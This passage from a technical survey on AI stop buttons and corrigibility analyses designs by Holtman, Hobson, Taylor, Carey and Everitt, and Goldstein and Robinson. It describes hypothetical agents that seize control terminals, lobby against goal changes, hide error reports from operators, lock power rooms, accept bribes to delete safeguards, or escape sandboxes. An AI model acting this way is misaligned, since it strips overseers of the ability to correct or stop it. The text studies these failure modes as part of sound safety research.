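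Holtman accepts that the agent may still damage an interlock while pursuing something else, because its learned model is wrong about what an action will do, or through a random exploratory action. It might also try to seize the button to make threats against people more effective. If it predicts that its overseers would win every race to the button, it has nothing to gain by trying. If it predicts that it could win, the predicted gain might be large enough to trigger the ceiling before it takes its first step. Holtman concedes that the gain might also fall short of the ceiling, which would leave the agent unsafe.

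### Replacing the agent's goal through a terminal

A stop button allows only one correction. Holtman also designs agents with an input terminal, through which people can replace the reward function while the agent is running. The owners of an agent meant to make people happy might begin by rewarding it for the number of people smiling. If they then realized that the agent could use drugs to make people smile, they could upload a new function that excludes anyone on those drugs. They could also keep a function ready for an emergency stop.

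The terminal is dangerous if the agent is a factual planner. In Holtman's example, the current function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips and leave the terminal alone, which allows at most 10 more in the next step, or make none and enter a new function that returns 10^10000 at every step. The second action scores higher, so the agent takes over the terminal. Even a 1% chance of winning a fight for the terminal would be worth 10^9998, far more than any number of paperclips it could make.

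When planning, the safer version scores every future step with the current reward function. The agent can still predict that typing in the huge function would change the signal from the terminal, but that change no longer affects any score. Making paperclips earns 10 in the first step and entering the new function earns 0, and later scores are the same either way, so the agent makes paperclips. If people upload a new function, the agent uses it the next time it plans. The agent always plans as if the current function will last forever, so this is never-pressed planning with a richer signal than B.

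The agent is indifferent only to the signal. The terminal is still a physical object in the planning model, and the agent might take it apart for spare parts or melt it down to make paperclips. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of parts and scrap metal closer, so that dismantling the terminal is never the easiest way to get them.

### A button that stays up or a button that does nothing

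In Holtman's planning models, people can press the button or use the terminal, but neither action halts the agent or changes its goal. Intervening to set B=0 instead holds the signal at "not pressed" whatever people do. The two designs give the same scores for Commit, Checkpoint and Quick, since the job runs to the end in both.

Setting B=0 and allowing for presses that have no effect on the agent lead to different choices when something besides the agent responds to the signal. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet that wins 1 if the button stays up and loses 100 if anyone presses it. An agent that allows for presses puts the chance of one at 30%, so it values the bet at −29.3 and refuses. An agent that sets B=0 values it at 1 and accepts. Both accept a bet with the same payoffs on whether the job will be finished. Similarly, if a press also shut down a second server, only the agent that allows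 for presses would plan for losing that server.

In both designs, if the operator in the planning model tries to stop the agent, they see it carry on. An agent that conditions on B=0 instead assumes that the operator didn't press, probably because nothing seemed wrong, so it doesn't plan for a frustrated operator.

### No checkpoints and no handover

The most direct drawback of never-pressed planning is that the agent doesn't prepare for being stopped. It keeps no working copies, writes no notes for whoever takes over, and starts work that is useful only if nobody interrupts it.

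Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, measured this in a simulated car factory run by an agent that plans perfectly. In each of 25 time steps, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, worth 2 each, or 10 electric cars, worth 1 each. After the sixth step, people use a terminal to change the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can postpone this change by L steps if it builds only 9 petrol cars and uses the remaining resources to lobby. An agent that took the change into account lobbied against it, and if its lobbying was powerful enough, the change never came. With a balancing term that compensated it for the change, the agent never lobbied at any value of L Holtman tried. Holtman later showed that this design produces the same behaviour as his safer terminal agent.

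The compensated agent planned as if petrol cars would always be worth 2. Holtman let it halt production for one step to build equipment that would raise output from 10 petrol cars to 16. Agents without the compensation invested only if, before the change, the extra output would at least make up for the lost production. The compensated agent invested even in the sixth step, just before the change, and never used the equipment.

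The agent also passed up improvements that would have helped it later. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), people switch the agent's goal with a button instead of a terminal, and the agent can improve the line that builds electric cars. It made the improvement when the new line would build 25 or more cars, since 25 electric cars are worth more than 10 petrol cars even before the button is pressed. It declined an improvement that would raise the number to 20, which would have doubled its output for the whole period after the press. The agent could calculate exactly when the press would come, but this didn't affect what it chose to build.

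Holtman calls this kind of planning "bureaucratic blindness" and partly defends it. A government office keeps awarding solar panel grants under the old rules until the day the new ones take effect, even if its staff know the grants aren't working. Project teams in large companies often list cancellation as a risk and then declare it out of scope. A team that plans this way never spends its budget lobbying managers not to cancel the project, so the managers stay in control.

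The comparison explains why a designer might accept an agent that plans as if no stop will come, but someone still has to make sure that the agent prepares for one. Holtman's fix is to build that preparation into the normal utility, where it counts even if the agent assumes that no stop will come. In one simulation, the machinery for electric cars fails at step 10 unless the agent protects it at step 3, which means making one fewer car. The compensated agent didn't protect it. It switched to electric cars after the press, built them for three steps, and then stood idle for the rest of the run. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which an agent pursuing the post-press goal could earn less than 5 points. With the penalty, the agent protected the machinery and still didn't lobby, because the penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes.

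For the database agent, the designer could subtract 25 from U_N for any plan that doesn't keep a working copy. Commit would then score 75 and Checkpoint 80, so the agent would choose Checkpoint with q still at 0. But it would also choose Checkpoint at p = 0.05, when Commit is really worth 92 and Checkpoint only 77. The designer has to decide in advance how much caution each job needs, when that decision could otherwise be based partly on the agent's own forecast of a stop.

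The designer must also know what to preserve. A penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars won't keep a factory ready to make paperclips. Holtman suggests using a large set of possible future goals and penalising the agent for losing the ability to pursue any of them. People could adjust these penalties through the terminal, but the penalties cover only the goals that someone thought to include.

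### Neglect of the stop mechanism

A never-pressed agent has equally little reason to look after the equipment that stops it. In *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, Hobson describes an AI that has to fill a cauldron. It can fill the cauldron straight away, break its stop button first, or press the button itself and do nothing more. Hobson gives the AI a causal graph (a diagram of what affects what), deletes every link leading into the stop button, and sets the button to "not pressed". The AI then has no reason to break or press the button, so it fills the cauldron.

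Hobson then supposes that a circuit breaker has failed and the button won't work until the AI repairs it. The AI is certain that nobody will press the button, so it sees the repair as a waste of time. The database agent would reason the same way about a broken order channel. If fixing it cost 1, Commit would score 99 with the repair and 100 without. The agent would therefore skip the repair, and the operator could not halt a job that was corrupting the records.

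Hobson later marked the design as obsolete because the agent would make the wrong side bets on whether anyone would press the button. He didn't cite the neglected breaker as a reason. He had also tried fixing the probability of a press at one half, which gives the AI a reason to have the breaker repaired. He acknowledged that he had independently reinvented a known proposal.

Holtman found that some never-pressed agents protect part of their stop mechanism. His simulated agent wouldn't allow changes to its post-press goal that could affect which cars it built. It let the value of a petrol car after the press rise from −2 to 0.5, since it would still build electric cars, but refused a rise to 1 or more, which could have led it to build petrol cars.

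The reason is that Holtman calculates the compensation for a press by assuming that the agent will pursue the shutdown goal properly from its present situation. Checkpoint, for example, has a compensation of 60. Suppose the agent deletes its shutdown goal and would then halt so badly that it earned 0. The compensation would still be 60, so a stopped agent would end up with 60 instead of 80. At p = 0.3, the deletion would therefore lower the plan's value by 6. If the agent simply planned with B=0, the deletion would not lower the plan's value.

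The same formula does not protect the equipment needed for a good halt. If the agent lets that equipment break, even a well-motivated agent could earn only 0 after a stop, but the compensation rises to 80, so the agent is no worse off. This is why the factory agent guarded its future goal but let the electric car machinery fail. Holtman's agent still includes the prediction of a press in its calculations, and in some cases this affects what it does, so he warns that it isn't quite accurate to say the agent believes nobody will ever press the button.

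A large enough bribe can also defeat the protection. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the compensation rule. The agent accepted 6 cars and then lobbied to delay the press. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the bribe had to reach 5,006 cars. He cautions that a very large penalty might lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to defending its reward function against remote dangers such as meteorites, or to give in to threats that aren't very credible.

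Small side benefits can also lead the agent to interfere with the button. When disabling or pressing it reduced that step's car production by 1%, the agent did neither. When it raised production by 1%, the agent did one or the other. Holtman proposes making interference lower production and treating silence as a press. A control centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and if the messages cease, the agent switches to its shutdown goal. A neglected channel may therefore lose the agent a day's work, but the operator can still stop it.

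Helper programs raise the same problem. Holtman let the factory agent build a second petrol car line, run by another agent, with or without a way to stop it, at the same cost. The compensated agent had no preference. When it also had the penalty for being unable to pursue the post-press goal, it chose the line it could stop. Neither version of the agent had a reason to make a line stoppable if the line built only engines, because the post-press goal counted finished cars. Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, so that what happens after the press would slightly affect its choices. It then built the stoppable line but also lobbied a little.

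### When people find the button dead

An operator who presses a stop button and sees the agent carry on will probably try to stop it another way. If the button has no effect in the agent's planning model, the model may also include people who respond by cutting the power or attacking the machine. The agent then has a reason to prevent that response, even though it has no stake in the button itself.

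In the database example, suppose the operator would cut the power after finding that the stop order had no effect, and that a power cut does the same damage as a stop. Commit's score in the planning model then falls back to 52, below Checkpoint's 62. If the agent could lock the power room, which subtracts 5 from the score but reduces the chance of a power cut to 0.01, Commit would score 93.4. The agent would therefore lock the room and go back to Commit. These scores are the same as the factual planner's, with the power switch in place of the stop signal.

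Locking the room doesn't block a real stop order, but other ways of avoiding a power cut do. For example, the agent might hide the error reports that would make the operator want to stop the job. In the planning model, this keeps the operator from reaching for the power switch, but in reality it keeps the operator from giving a stop order that would have worked. Taylor recognised that her die has the same problem. On the rare occasions when the mechanism holds the button up, people may be pushing it, and the agent wants to keep them from trying other ways to stop it.

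A reader raised a similar objection in the discussion of *AGI agent safety by iteratively improving the utility function*, Holtman's online post about his work. The reader argued that people who used the terminal and saw it do nothing would try to fix the robot, so the robot would have an incentive to avoid situations in which they use the terminal. Holtman agreed that this incentive remains. He added that it also appears in agents that have nothing left to learn, so it isn't a fault in the agent's learning.

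Holtman had simulated the conflict in a second version of the car factory. The people again change the agent's goal after the sixth step unless it lobbies for a delay. If the agent keeps building petrol cars, they try the terminal again without success and conclude that something is broken. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they attack the factory and disable the machinery for petrol cars but not the machinery for electric cars. The agent can lobby to postpone the attack too.

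The attack occurs only in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate its compensation. It never happens in the simulated real world, because the terminal works there and the agent switches to electric cars as soon as its goal changes. In the imagined future, the agent ignores the terminal and keeps its old goal, under which 10 petrol cars are worth 20 points and 10 electric cars are worth 10. The agent therefore loses 10 points for every step remaining after the attack, while it loses 2 points for an act of lobbying. Delaying the people's decision to use the terminal also delays the imagined attack.

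| Lobbying power (L) | Does the agent lobby before the real change of goal? |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.3 | No |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 5 | No |

In the first version of the factory, the same agent didn't lobby at any of the values Holtman tried. When the factory included people who fight back, the manipulation returned at values in the middle of the range.

The imagined futures suggest why early lobbying disappears again at higher values of L. At L = 1, the agent can hold off the attack by lobbying after the change, and doesn't need to start immediately, so lobbying beforehand would gain it nothing. Holtman finds it encouraging that the safeguard works better as the agent becomes more powerful. That may not hold in richer settings, because lobbying is the only form of manipulation in the factory and a powerful agent in the real world would have many others. A designer also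 wouldn't know where on the scale an agent stood, and an agent that grew steadily more persuasive would pass through the middle of the range before reaching the top.

Telling people not to resist if the button fails would work only if the agent believed that they would comply, and people who think a dangerous machine has stopped obeying them have good reason not to. Holtman considers changing the planning model instead, if it is transparent enough for a designer to edit. Giving the people in the model powerful weapons would make most agents less willing to start a fight, but it could make the terminal agent more dangerous, because it would have more reason to prevent a worse attack. He thinks it would be better to remove some of the people's real weapons from the model, so that the agent doesn't plan around them. In the database example, deleting the power switch from the model would restore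 Commit's score to 100 and remove the agent's reason to lock the power room. The designer would have to do the same for every other means of resistance the agent could foresee.

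## Planning as if the stop is certain

An agent with q = 1 scores every plan as if a stop order were certain, so it ignores U_N and counts only U_S. Its behavior then depends on when the order comes in its planning model. If, in that model, someone has already pressed the signal when the agent chooses its first action, the agent moves no records, because the old database is still running and the easiest way to halt in good order is to leave it alone.

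If the order comes at a known later time, the agent can do useful work before then, but it will do so only if U_S rewards that work. U_S does reward it in the database example, where Quick still scores 50 after a stop. Checkpoint scores 20 and Commit −60, so with q = 1 the agent chooses Quick.

At p = 0.3, Quick's true value is 12 less than Checkpoint's. The loss is larger when stops are rarer, reaching 50 if a stop never comes and the agent could have finished Commit. When p is 0.5 or more, no plan beats Quick, so the assumption causes no loss. An agent that conditions on B=1 instead of intervening to set it also treats the press as evidence of a hazard, such as the faulty disk.

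### Bets on a stop

The always-pressed agent makes the opposite betting mistakes to the never-pressed agent. Suppose a bet wins 100 if the job runs to the end and loses 1 if a stop comes. If the probability of a stop is p = 0.3, the bet is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1 = 69.7, but the agent values it at −1 and refuses. It would refuse any bet against a stop, however large the prize. It would also take the other side of this bet, winning 1 if a stop comes and losing 100 if not, even though that side is worth −69.7.

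The agent also overpays for insurance. A policy that pays 60 after a stop is worth 18 at p = 0.3, but the agent would pay anything up to 60 for it. At a price of 59, it would lose 41 on average. A supplier who understood this could charge the agent heavily for the right to cancel an order early.

### Work that pays off later

Planning as if the stop is certain also changes how the agent values investment. Suppose a job has ten steps and each step of work yields a reward of 10. The agent can instead spend the first two steps improving its tools, which yields no reward but raises the reward for every later step to 30. The table compares the total reward from each plan if the work ends after different numbers of steps.

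| Work ends after | Work from the start | Invest first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 20 | 0 | Work |
| Step 3 | 30 | 30 | Either |
| Step 4 | 40 | 60 | Invest |
| Step 10 | 100 | 240 | Invest |

An agent that assumes a stop after step 2 works from the start. If the real chance of that stop is 0.3 and the job otherwise runs for all ten steps, working has an expected return of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, and investing has an expected return of 0.7 × 240 = 168. The assumption lowers the agent's expected return by 92. An agent that assumes no stop would invest, which is the right choice here, although it would end up with nothing if the stop came.

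The timing of the assumed stop matters as much as its certainty. An agent that is sure it will be stopped after step 9 invests just as much as an agent that assumes it will never be stopped. It becomes hasty only when the stop is too close for it to recoup the investment.

### Holtman's short-horizon agent

If step 2 passes without a stop, the agent needs a new stop date to plan for. If the designer always set that date two steps ahead, the agent would never invest and would earn 100 over the ten steps, 140 less than it could have.

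Holtman describes such an agent but defines it by its planning horizon rather than by a stop signal. Its planning model covers only the next N steps, and it replans at every step, so it can keep acting indefinitely. In the investment example, it would start improving its tools if N were 4 or more.

Holtman regards this short-sightedness as a possible safety feature. The agent never develops capabilities that would help it only after N steps, so its overseers have less to anticipate when they try to interpret its actions. Mistakes in the reward function about the far future also have no immediate effect on safety. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its failure to plan further ahead.

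A short horizon reduces the incentive to block a stop but doesn't remove it. Thornley proves that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate their stop button. Suppose a factual planner has finished improving its tools and has eight steps left, worth 240. If an immediate stop would leave it with no further earnings, it would give up as much as 0.29 × 240 = 69.6 to cut the chance of that stop from 0.3 to 0.01. With a horizon of two steps, it would give up as much as 0.29 × 60 = 17.4. An agent with a fixed signal would give up nothing in either case.

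The fixed signal also keeps the agent from valuing a longer run that its operators would gladly allow. Asking for eight more steps and then investing would gain the company 220, but the agent's planning model still has the stop coming after step 2, so the agent sees no benefit in asking.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that postpones the end. Even if the longer game offers vastly more coins, the trained agent picks a length at random and collects as many coins as it can in that time.

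Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off having kept his tax money. This reasoning ignores that paying his taxes makes jail less likely. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax. A stop signal design deliberately makes the agent ignore how its actions affect its chance of being stopped, so the lost performance is justified only if the agent would otherwise be likely to interfere with the signal.

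### What happens after the stop

Planning as if the stop is certain can make an agent cautious or careless, depending on what U_S counts. In the database example, the always-pressed agent avoids Commit because U_S includes the harm from leaving the database broken. Suppose U_S counted only the records moved by the time of the stop, and Commit would have moved 70 units' worth by then, compared with 50 for Quick and 40 for Checkpoint. The same agent would then choose Commit, because U_S would no longer include the harm from the broken database.

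Holtman's short-horizon agent has this weakness when harm appears after its N steps. Its planning model ends there and has no term for the state the agent leaves behind. This protects the agent from wrong rewards for later events, but it also means that correct penalties for later harm don't restrain it.

Counting benefits that come after the stop can keep the agent from acting hastily in the investment example. If another worker takes over after step 2 and uses the improved tools for the remaining eight steps, investing produces a total of 240, compared with 100 for working from the start. An agent whose U_S included the successor's work would therefore invest even though it was certain to be stopped.

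However, an agent that gets credit for later work may try to keep that work going. It could leave a helper program running to finish moving the records, which would defeat the purpose of the stop. A designer therefore needs U_S to count damage after the stop without rewarding unauthorised work by anything the agent leaves running.

### Agents that want to be stopped

An always-pressed agent gains nothing by causing a stop, because in its planning model the stop comes anyway. If it could guarantee a stop by giving up 5 points, doing so would lower Quick's score from 50 to 45. An agent that wants to be stopped can gain by causing a stop. If it values a stop at 100 and cares about nothing else, a 30% chance of a stop is worth 30 to it, and giving up 5 points to guarantee the stop raises this to 95.

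Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building agents whose only final goal is their own shutdown. An agent with free access to its off button would press it and do no work, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes as fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson therefore put obstacles between the agent and its shutdown, which people remove in return for completed tasks.

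For example, people worried about hacking could give an agent the goal of being shut down, then lock its stop button in a safe that opens only when someone breaks a code. An agent that can't break the code works to earn access to the button. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the goal acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability. This bargain would fail with an always-pressed agent, which has no reason to work for a stop it already expects.

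Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. A designer could define shutdown as computing activity below some threshold and reward the agent in training whenever it pressed the button. They also expect a shutdown goal to lead to less of the endless checking that other goals can encourage. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips might keep counting them, or make more in case it had miscounted, but an agent that has shut down can't do anything further.

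Soares and colleagues raised the main objection, warning that such an agent would manipulate people into stopping it. Goldstein and Robinson answer that designers can make misbehaviour a poor route to shutdown. They suggest a "slow shutdown", which keeps a misbehaving agent on but leaves it too little computing power to continue the manipulation. For example, if an agent designed to draw cute animals produced disturbing images to get itself stopped, its designers could start again with a better arrangement.

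This answer works best if the first attempts at manipulation are mild and easy to recognise. A more capable agent might begin with a serious threat, and people would have to refuse to shut it down even though doing so could end the threat. Goldstein and Robinson accept that nobody may be able to design suitable obstacles for a superintelligent agent. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development and giving deployed agents other goals, but the deployed agents would then lack the tripwire.

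The agent's behaviour also depends on its exact goal. An agent whose goal is only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off. An agent whose goal is permanent shutdown might see being restarted as a threat to that goal. Goldstein and Robinson mention a more extreme case in which an agent regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy the world to make sure none survives. They also accept that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist having its goal changed, because the change would make it less likely to shut down.

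Training could also give an agent a slightly different goal, such as pressing the button, and the agent might then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that learns to value the steps leading to shutdown. Such an agent may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting rewards for those steps.

### Shutdown as a first goal with work as the second

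In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) adds a second objective to the proposal. The agent's primary goal is to shut down "gracefully and quickly", and it does useful work only if it can't. Conitzer places the agent inside two nested sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability could get out and reach the off button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible.

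For instance, the designers could set up a public website that triggers shutdown when the agent visits it. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access could then achieve its primary goal at once and would have no need to use the access for anything else.

The agent is required to shut down quickly and gracefully because it could otherwise do so badly. It might blow up the world, or release other AI systems to check that it had really stopped. It might also spend a long time changing the world to make its shutdown plan more reliable. Conitzer acknowledges that "gracefully" is hard to specify. He also notes that an agent trained to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task.

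The agent could waste its time looking for a way out, though Conitzer thinks designers can make giving up and working the better choice before long. He worries more that people could come to depend on an agent that fails to escape for years and then succeeds. He therefore prefers obstacles that an agent overcomes either immediately or never.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using the scheme would never create a dangerous system, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. The developers must test a system between those two levels before building anything stronger, and that system must escape and press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger systems. The proof would fail if ability jumped suddenly, or if a company responded to the shutdown by strengthening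 the inner sandbox and trying again.

### Preparing for an orderly halt

Assuming a certain stop is a poor way to plan a whole job, but including the pressed case in the objective is still useful because the agent's score then depends on how well a stop would go. Suppose the database agent can write handover notes, which takes 4 off its score but adds 20 to Checkpoint's payoff after a stop. At p = 0.3, the notes are worth 0.3 × 20 − 4 = 2. A never-pressed agent values them at −4 and doesn't write them, while an always-pressed agent values them at 16. If the designer uses a weighted average of the two cases, the agent writes the notes whenever the pressed case has a weight above 0.2.

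The pressed case can also give the agent a reason to repair its stop mechanism, depending on which event B represents. Suppose the order channel is broken, fixing it lowers the score by 1, and U_S is −100 if the agent keeps working after the operator orders a stop. If B=1 means that the operator has sent the order, the broken channel keeps the order from reaching the agent, so the agent keeps working. Fixing the channel raises Checkpoint's score in the pressed case from −100 to 19.

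If B=1 means that the order has reached the agent, intervening to set B=1 bypasses the channel. In its planning model, the agent receives the order even if the channel is broken, so repairing the channel only lowers Checkpoint's score from 20 to 19. A designer who wants the agent to maintain the whole mechanism must therefore set the signal at the operator's end. The same reasoning applies to Hobson's circuit breaker, which came between the button and the shutdown.

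Carey and Everitt's shutdown utility gives a large penalty if the agent or any helper program is still running after an order to stop. This penalty gives a causally indifferent agent a reason not to build helpers that would ignore the order, whereas a utility-indifferent agent may build them.

But a penalty for staying on doesn't reward an orderly halt. Carey and Everitt point out that abruptly switching off a system running an electricity network could be dangerous, and that the system should ideally return control to its users. They call an agent cautious if people can expect no net harm from shutting it down at any time. Otherwise, an agent could avoid a stop by making itself indispensable, since even an attentive operator would hesitate to cause a blackout.

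The proof that causal indifference gives people proper control assumes that the best policies are cautious. To give the agent a reason to be cautious, a designer could make U_S depend on the condition of whatever the agent leaves behind. For the database agent, U_S would penalize broken or missing records and reward a working copy that the operator can use without the agent's help.

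## Planning with a fixed probability of being stopped

An agent whose q is strictly between 0 and 1 gives some weight to finishing its job and some to being stopped. In the database example, it scores Commit at 100 − 160q, Checkpoint at 80 − 60q and Quick at 50. Commit and Checkpoint tie at q = 0.2, and Checkpoint and Quick tie at q = 0.5, so the agent chooses Commit when q is below 0.2, Checkpoint when it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and Quick when it is above 0.5.

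The agent's choice of plan changes only at these two thresholds, so a q of 0.21 and a q of 0.49 lead to the same plan. If the real probability of a stop is 0.3, a designer who guesses 0.4 still gets the plan that the correct value would have produced. Errors in q matter more for side bets.

### The price of a side bet

Suppose a bet wins 1 if the job runs to the end and loses L if the agent is stopped. An agent that plans with a fixed stop probability q values the bet at (1 − q) − qL, so it accepts whenever L is below (1 − q)/q. This limit is 99 at q = 0.01, about 2.33 at q = 0.3, 1 at q = 0.5 and about 0.11 at q = 0.9. The limit grows without bound as q approaches 0, so the never-pressed agent accepts the bet however large L is. At q = 1 the limit is 0, and the agent refuses every such bet.

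If q differs from p, the agent will accept some bets that lose on average. A ticket that pays 1 if a stop comes is worth p on average, but the agent values it at q. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, someone could sell the agent tickets for just under 0.5 and make an average of almost 0.2 on each. If q were 0.1 instead, someone could buy tickets from the agent for just over 0.1 and make the same average profit.

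When q equals p, nobody can profit just by knowing p, but someone who can change p can still profit. A buyer could pay the agent slightly more than 0.3 for each ticket and then provoke a stop, making almost 0.7 per ticket. A factual planner that foresaw this would charge more. The agent with a fixed q wouldn't, because its planning model keeps the probability of a press the same whatever anyone does.

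### Matching, equal and outdated values of q

If q equals p, and p is the same for every plan, the agent ranks the three plans correctly. At 0.3 it chooses Checkpoint.

A designer who can't estimate p might weight the two cases equally (q = 0.5), as Carey and Everitt do. Checkpoint and Quick then both score 50, so the agent could choose either. If p is 0.3, choosing Quick would lose 12.

An accurate q can also become outdated. Engineers might fix the fault behind most of the stops, so that p falls from 0.3 to 0.05, or a new operator might stop jobs more readily. The table shows the agent's loss compared with the best of the three plans. Where the last column has two figures, they are the losses from Checkpoint and from Quick.

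| Real probability of a stop (p) | Best plan and its real value | Loss with q = 0.3 | Loss with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Commit, 92 | 15 | 15 or 42 |
| 0.3 | Checkpoint, 62 | 0 | 0 or 12 |
| 0.6 | Quick, 50 | 6 | 6 or 0 |

The designer could update q as conditions change, though an agent that can influence the update may have a reason to do so.

A single q also can't represent a stop whose probability depends on the plan. Suppose dismantling the old database makes the operator nervous, so the operator stops Commit half the time but the other plans only one time in ten. Commit is then worth 20 and Checkpoint 74, but an agent with q = 0.1 scores Commit at 84 and chooses it. Giving each plan its actual stop probability would correct the error, but would make the agent a factual planner again.

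### When q is a belief and when it is only a weight

The score multiplies U_S by q, so changing the scale of U_S has the same effect as changing q. Suppose the designer multiplies U_S by a positive constant k. The score becomes

(1 − q) E[U_N | do(B=0)] + qk E[U_S | do(B=1)]

Dividing this by 1 − q + qk doesn't change the ranking of the plans. The result is the score of an agent that has the original U_S and a different probability of a press:

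q′ = qk / (1 − q + qk)

Multiplying U_S by k multiplies the agent's effective odds of a stop by k, so q′/(1 − q′) = k × q/(1 − q). With q = 0.05 and k = 10, the agent behaves as if q were about 0.34 and chooses Checkpoint instead of Commit. With q = 0.5 and k = 3/7, it behaves as if q were exactly 0.3. Its side bets change in the same way, because U_S also includes what the agent wins or loses on a bet after a stop.

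Nobody could therefore work out q from the agent's choices without knowing the scale of U_S. If U_N and U_S both measure the company's money, q = 0.3 means the agent plans as if it had a 30% chance of being stopped. If U_N is the number of records moved and U_S is a grade for the halt from 0 to 10, q = 0.3 has no such meaning, and the designer would gain nothing by matching it to the observed rate of stops.

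The zero point of U_S has no effect here, although it matters a great deal for a factual planner. Adding 1,000 to every value of U_S adds 1,000q to every plan's score, so the ranking stays the same.

### Bets on what people intend

Even if the scales match and q equals p, an agent that intervenes on the signal makes mistakes about the people who control it. Suppose people reach for the button with probability 0.3, and the button is pressed exactly when they reach for it. An agent that intervenes with q = 0.3 assigns the right probability to both reaching and pressing. But the intervention cuts the link between them, so the planning model treats them as independent.

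| Event | Real probability | Probability in the planning model |
|---|---|---|
| People reach and the signal is pressed | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| People reach and the signal is not pressed | 0 | 0.21 |
| People don't reach and the signal is pressed | 0 | 0.21 |
| People don't reach and the signal is not pressed | 0.7 | 0.49 |

Now someone offers the agent a bet that pays 2 if reaching and pressing differ and loses 1 if they agree. In the planning model they differ with probability 0.42, so the agent values the bet at 0.42 × 2 − 0.58 × 1 = 0.26 and accepts. In reality they always agree, so the agent loses 1 every time, whereas a bet at the wrong q loses money only on average.

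This is the first of two problems that Taylor found in her own causal design. The agent cares only about the rare cases in which the die sets the button, and in those cases people's intentions don't affect the button. Taylor pointed out that another agent with ordinary beliefs could take the other side of such bets.

Changing q doesn't solve the problem, because the agent values the bet at 1.2q − 0.1, which is never close to −1. At q = 0 it would refuse this bet but accept one with a prize of 3 instead of 2. An agent that conditions on the signal values the original bet at −1 for every q, because it infers that people reached if the signal is pressed and didn't reach if it isn't. Conditioning keeps the link between the signal and its causes, which gives the right answer here but also lets the agent manage the news.

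The value of ordinary preparations can also depend on people's intentions. Suppose that whenever the operator means to stop the job, she asks a colleague who knows it well to stand by. The agent can write handover notes, which reduces value by 4 but adds 20 if a stop comes and no colleague is available. In reality, a colleague is always there when a stop comes, so writing the notes loses 4. In the planning model, no colleague is available for 70% of stops. With a stop probability of 0.3, the agent therefore values the notes at 0.3 × 0.7 × 20 − 4 = 0.2 and writes them.

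### Waiting for the signal

In Taylor's example, the button can be pressed only at one particular time. Before then, the agent pursues a weighted mixture of U_N and U_S, and afterwards it pursues only one of them, depending on whether the button was pressed. Taylor expected the agent to gather resources beforehand and postpone important decisions until it knew which utility it would pursue.

In the database example, suppose the agent has the option of waiting until that time before doing anything. If no stop comes, it carries out Commit in full and scores 100. If a stop comes, it hasn't touched the old database, and U_S is 40. Ignoring any penalty for the delay, waiting scores 100 − 60q. At q = 0.3 this is 82, compared with 62 for Checkpoint, so the agent will wait if the delay lowers the score by less than 20.

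The advantage of waiting is 20 for any q from 0.2 to 0.5. Below 0.2 it is 100q, which is zero at q = 0, where the agent's planning model leaves no uncertainty about which utility it will pursue. Above 0.5 the advantage is 50 − 60q, which reaches zero at about q = 0.83. The incentive to delay therefore comes from giving real weight to both being stopped and not being stopped.

The delay is sensible if q matches p, but the agent delays too readily if p is much lower than q. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.01, waiting is actually worth 99.4 before subtracting the loss from the delay. That is only 1 more than starting Commit at once, yet the agent would give up almost 20 to wait.

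Gathering resources is harder to discourage by adjusting q. If extra computing power would add 10 to the agent's utility whether or not it was stopped, that power would be worth 10 at every q. To discourage the agent from accumulating it, a designer would have to penalize the accumulation in both utilities.

### What causal indifference guarantees

Carey and Everitt give a formal account of when an agent with both cases in its objective stays under human control. In their model, the agent makes a decision, a human makes a request H, and the agent makes another decision. A separate variable S records whether the agent and any helper programs have actually shut down. H=0 is a request to shut down and H=1 means "continue", which is the reverse of the coding for B. In this coding, the causal indifference score is

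E[U_N | do(H=1)] + E[U_S | do(H=0)]

The normal utility therefore applies when the agent is told to continue. Someone who read H=1 as "pressed" would build an agent that kept working after a stop order and shut down without one.

The desired property, shutdown instructability, has three parts. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down with certainty if an intervention sets H to 0. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human requests a shutdown whenever their information implies that letting the agent continue would be worse. It must also be cautious, meaning that a shutdown is worth at least 0 to the human on average. A human who always requests a shutdown counts as vigilant, so the definition allows unnecessary stops.

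An agent that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least 0 for the human. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop and it complies. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which is worth at least 0 under the caution condition.

For causal indifference, Carey and Everitt use a shutdown utility of −k if anything is still running and 0 otherwise. They then make two assumptions:

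- For every sufficiently large k, the policies with the highest scores ensure vigilance and are cautious.
- At least one obedient policy exists.

They prove that the agent is then shutdown instructable for some k. The first assumption directly guarantees vigilance and caution, so the proof only has to establish obedience. It does this by choosing k large enough that no gain in U_N could make up for even a small chance of staying on.

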